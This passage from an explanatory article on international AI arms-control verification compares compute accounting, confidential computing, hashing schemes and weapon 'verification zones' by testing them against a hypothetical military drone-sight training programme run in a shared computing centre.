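The proposals by Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. The example programme, with 500 chips for 40 days, is outside that range. They chose this scale because checking smaller projects would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing. They mention military limits as a possible use of their system. Such a limit might restrict the weapons data used to train a large model, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Recognising vehicles from a drone is one such application.

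Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. Later, chips might prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. This would require chips that can protect their secret digital keys from the state that owns them. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods they survey to need years of research, but argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Their argument is sound for counting chips but less helpful for detecting military work, because armies will be especially reluctant to grant access.

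Harack and colleagues at Oxford make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing a model needs, that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even that work. Their five-year estimate for data-centre rules is meant to hold even on these assumptions. One of their schemes would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted to examine confidential material.

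AI-enabled weapons may be harder to verify than data centres because weapons move around and armies are reluctant to let rivals examine them. A model trained in a data centre would therefore become harder to verify once it was copied to a drone.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the amount of computation a data centre's chips could have performed with the amount shown in its records. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

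The operator declares its training runs and other work, and the monitor adds up the operations they required. A total close to 10²⁶ leaves no room for another large run, but an error of 5 per cent would leave 5 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, enough for about seven programmes like the example. Such an error is easy to make. The monitor would underestimate the chips' output by about 5 per cent if it assumed they achieved 40 per cent of their maximum when they achieved 42.

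Accounting is therefore better at excluding very large violations than small ones. A secret run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would use half the month's capacity and would be hard to miss. The method is also more sensitive in a smaller centre, where the same percentage error represents fewer operations. The 4,000 chips in the example centre provide 3.84 million chip-hours in 40 days, so a 5 per cent error is 192,000 chip-hours. This is well below the 480,000 that the firm used, so the monitor could notice if the firm's run were missing from the log.

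The monitor also needs to know whether the log describes the work accurately. Baker and colleagues, as well as Scher and Thiergart, suggest re-running samples of the declared work on trusted machines and comparing the results. If a data centre logs 10,000 jobs a month and misdescribes 10 of them, a monitor who re-runs 300 at random has a 26 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. If the misreporting and the checks continue at this rate for six months, the chance rises to 84 per cent. Sampling is a reasonable deterrent against repeated cheating but a weak one against a single 40-day project.

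None of these checks would expose the example programme. The computing centre can truthfully record 480,000 chip-hours for a model that recognises objects in aerial images, so the re-run will match the record.

### Can a monitor recognise military work without reading the data?

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange large amounts of data continually, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic in and out of the group of chips doing the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to restrict what chips can do. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, which would allow it to answer text questions but not to take part efficiently in a large training run. They think classifying work from measurements such as power use alone would be difficult if a state was trying to mislead the monitor.

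Even a perfect classifier of this kind would distinguish training from use, but not military from civilian work. A model that finds tanks and one that finds capsized boats can have the same structure and learn from the same number of images of the same size. Only the images and their labels then differ, and the chips perform practically the same operations and draw practically the same power. None of the proposals described here offers a way to distinguish military from civilian models by power, heat or traffic volume.

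The user's identity is the best clue, apart from the data itself, to whether computing is military. If an army has its own data centre, a monitor can count everything there except payroll software and weather forecasts as military, without examining any of it. A shared centre's log will list users such as an electronics firm with both civilian and military customers, whose identity doesn't show which customers the work is for.

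*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system for monitoring compliance with AI rules in general, also argues that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, reveal little about whether anyone is following detailed rules. It proposes instead recording each piece of work precisely enough for someone to check its inputs and outputs later.

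### What confidential computing might change

Confidential computing uses security features in a chip to let an agreed program examine encrypted data without revealing them to a rival or anyone else. Both sides first inspect the program. The chip then runs it and signs the answer, which can be as short as yes or no, to show that it came from that program.

Suppose the firm in the example programme trained its model on 2 million aerial images, 200,000 of which show tanks. The agreed program counts images of armoured vehicles and reports to the other government whether they exceed 5 per cent of the total, without showing it any of the images. If the program finds all the tanks but also mistakes 1 in 100 of the other images for tanks, it will count 218,000 images, or about 11 per cent, and answer yes. In a wholly civilian collection of the same size, it would count about 20,000, or 1 per cent,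 and answer no.

The method can test the monitor's third question directly, which the outside measurements cannot. But the answer might also be yes for a charity that maps wrecked tanks so that crews can remove them, so the monitor would have to consider who the user's customers are as well. Someone would also have to confirm that the firm had trained its model on these images and not on others, perhaps by repeating part of the training.

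Nvidia, Huawei and Google are among the companies that have built or announced chips with such features. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features to run AI safety tests confidentially, in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-technology group OpenMined. The pilot shows that organisations that want to cooperate can use the method, but not that the method would withstand a state's attempt to interfere with its own chips. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

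The working draft proposes a design meant to avoid relying on the AI chips. Devices on the data centre's cables would calculate digital fingerprints of the traffic, called hashes, and give only these to the monitor. The operator would keep the underlying data. The monitor could later choose periods at random, and the operator would have to feed the data from those periods into a sealed computer that reported only an agreed result. If someone had altered the data, its hashes would no longer match those given to the monitor.

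A mismatch could also come from a faulty cable or a stray memory error, so the draft calls for extensive testing to learn how often innocent faults occur, and for both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate them. The aim is for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design is at an early stage, and the draft invites security experts to find mistakes in it.

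### Metering military computing, or inspecting the weapon

Monitoring all large-scale computing would affect many companies that have nothing to do with the armed forces. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) propose monitoring only the computing behind military AI. They hypothesise that the amount of computing is more closely related to particular dangers in military systems than in AI generally. If experiments confirmed this, states could limit military computing without restricting civilian innovation.

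There is reason to doubt it for target recognition, where a fairly small model may be enough. The larger difficulty is that measuring military computing requires first defining what counts as military. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that military institutions develop, operate or use. During its 40 days of training, the example model meets none of these conditions, because a firm is developing it on a city's machines with a science grant. It would meet the definition once the army adopted it, after most of the computing was done. A limit on military computing could even encourage armies to leave more of the development to civilian organisations.

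The alternative is to examine the finished weapon. In *AI Verification*, a study for CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) looks for a way to check whether AI can control a particular function, such as the decision to fire, without inspecting the whole system. Drones and similar machines consist of many subsystems, including sensors, navigation and weapons release. The owner could keep most of them secret, and inspectors would assume that those parts contained AI. They would examine only the critical subsystem, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification zone, and trace where its instructions came from. If the instructions to fire could come only from a soldier's controls, the weapon would comply, whatever the secret parts contained.

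Software can change after an inspection, so the study also suggests recording a hash of the approved code and checking later that the running code still matches it. A sensor could monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit when they run, since an unusual pattern might indicate new code. Mittelsteadt says that engineers still need to establish whether these ideas are technically viable and practical to operate.

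This approach is better for checking a promise of human control, such as the one Bessent attributed to Trump and Xi, than for checking a limit on developing military AI. An inspector could approve the example firm's drone sight because a soldier has to fire the weapon, yet learn nothing about the model, the grant or the computing centre. States would also have to let rivals examine working weapons, a political obstacle that Harack and colleagues expect to persist.

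### What would work in the shared computing centre

The methods differ greatly in how far anyone has tested them.

| Method | Tests so far | What it could add about the example programme |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Regular use on large sites | The centre's approximate size |
| Thermal images | Published image of a bitcoin-mining centre | Whether the centre is busy |
| Tracing chip sales | Researchers have identified most owners | That the centre owns the 500 chips |
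| Counting chips on site | Possible now, but no AI agreement provides for it | That all 4,000 chips are present |
| Compute accounting with re-runs | Proposals only, as a check between rival states | That the log is complete and truthful |
| Confidential computing | A pilot between cooperating organisations | Whether the training images show armoured vehicles |
| Hashes and sealed audits | An early design | The same, with less reliance on the AI chips |
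| Metering military computing alone | An untested hypothesis | Nothing until the army adopts the model |
| Verification zones in weapons | A proposal | Whether a soldier controls the firing of the finished weapon |

The methods researchers have used most provide information about buildings and chips, and only less mature methods cover the content of the work. A monitor could still need less untested technology if it combined the centre's log with other records. Suppose 80 organisations use the centre in a year, and procurement notices and company accounts identify four of them as army suppliers. The monitor could ask for a confidential check of only those four. The example firm would be among them because it already sells sights to the army.

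Such a check could even take place after the 40 days of training, if the state had made sure that the centre recorded a hash of the training data at the time and that the firm kept the images.
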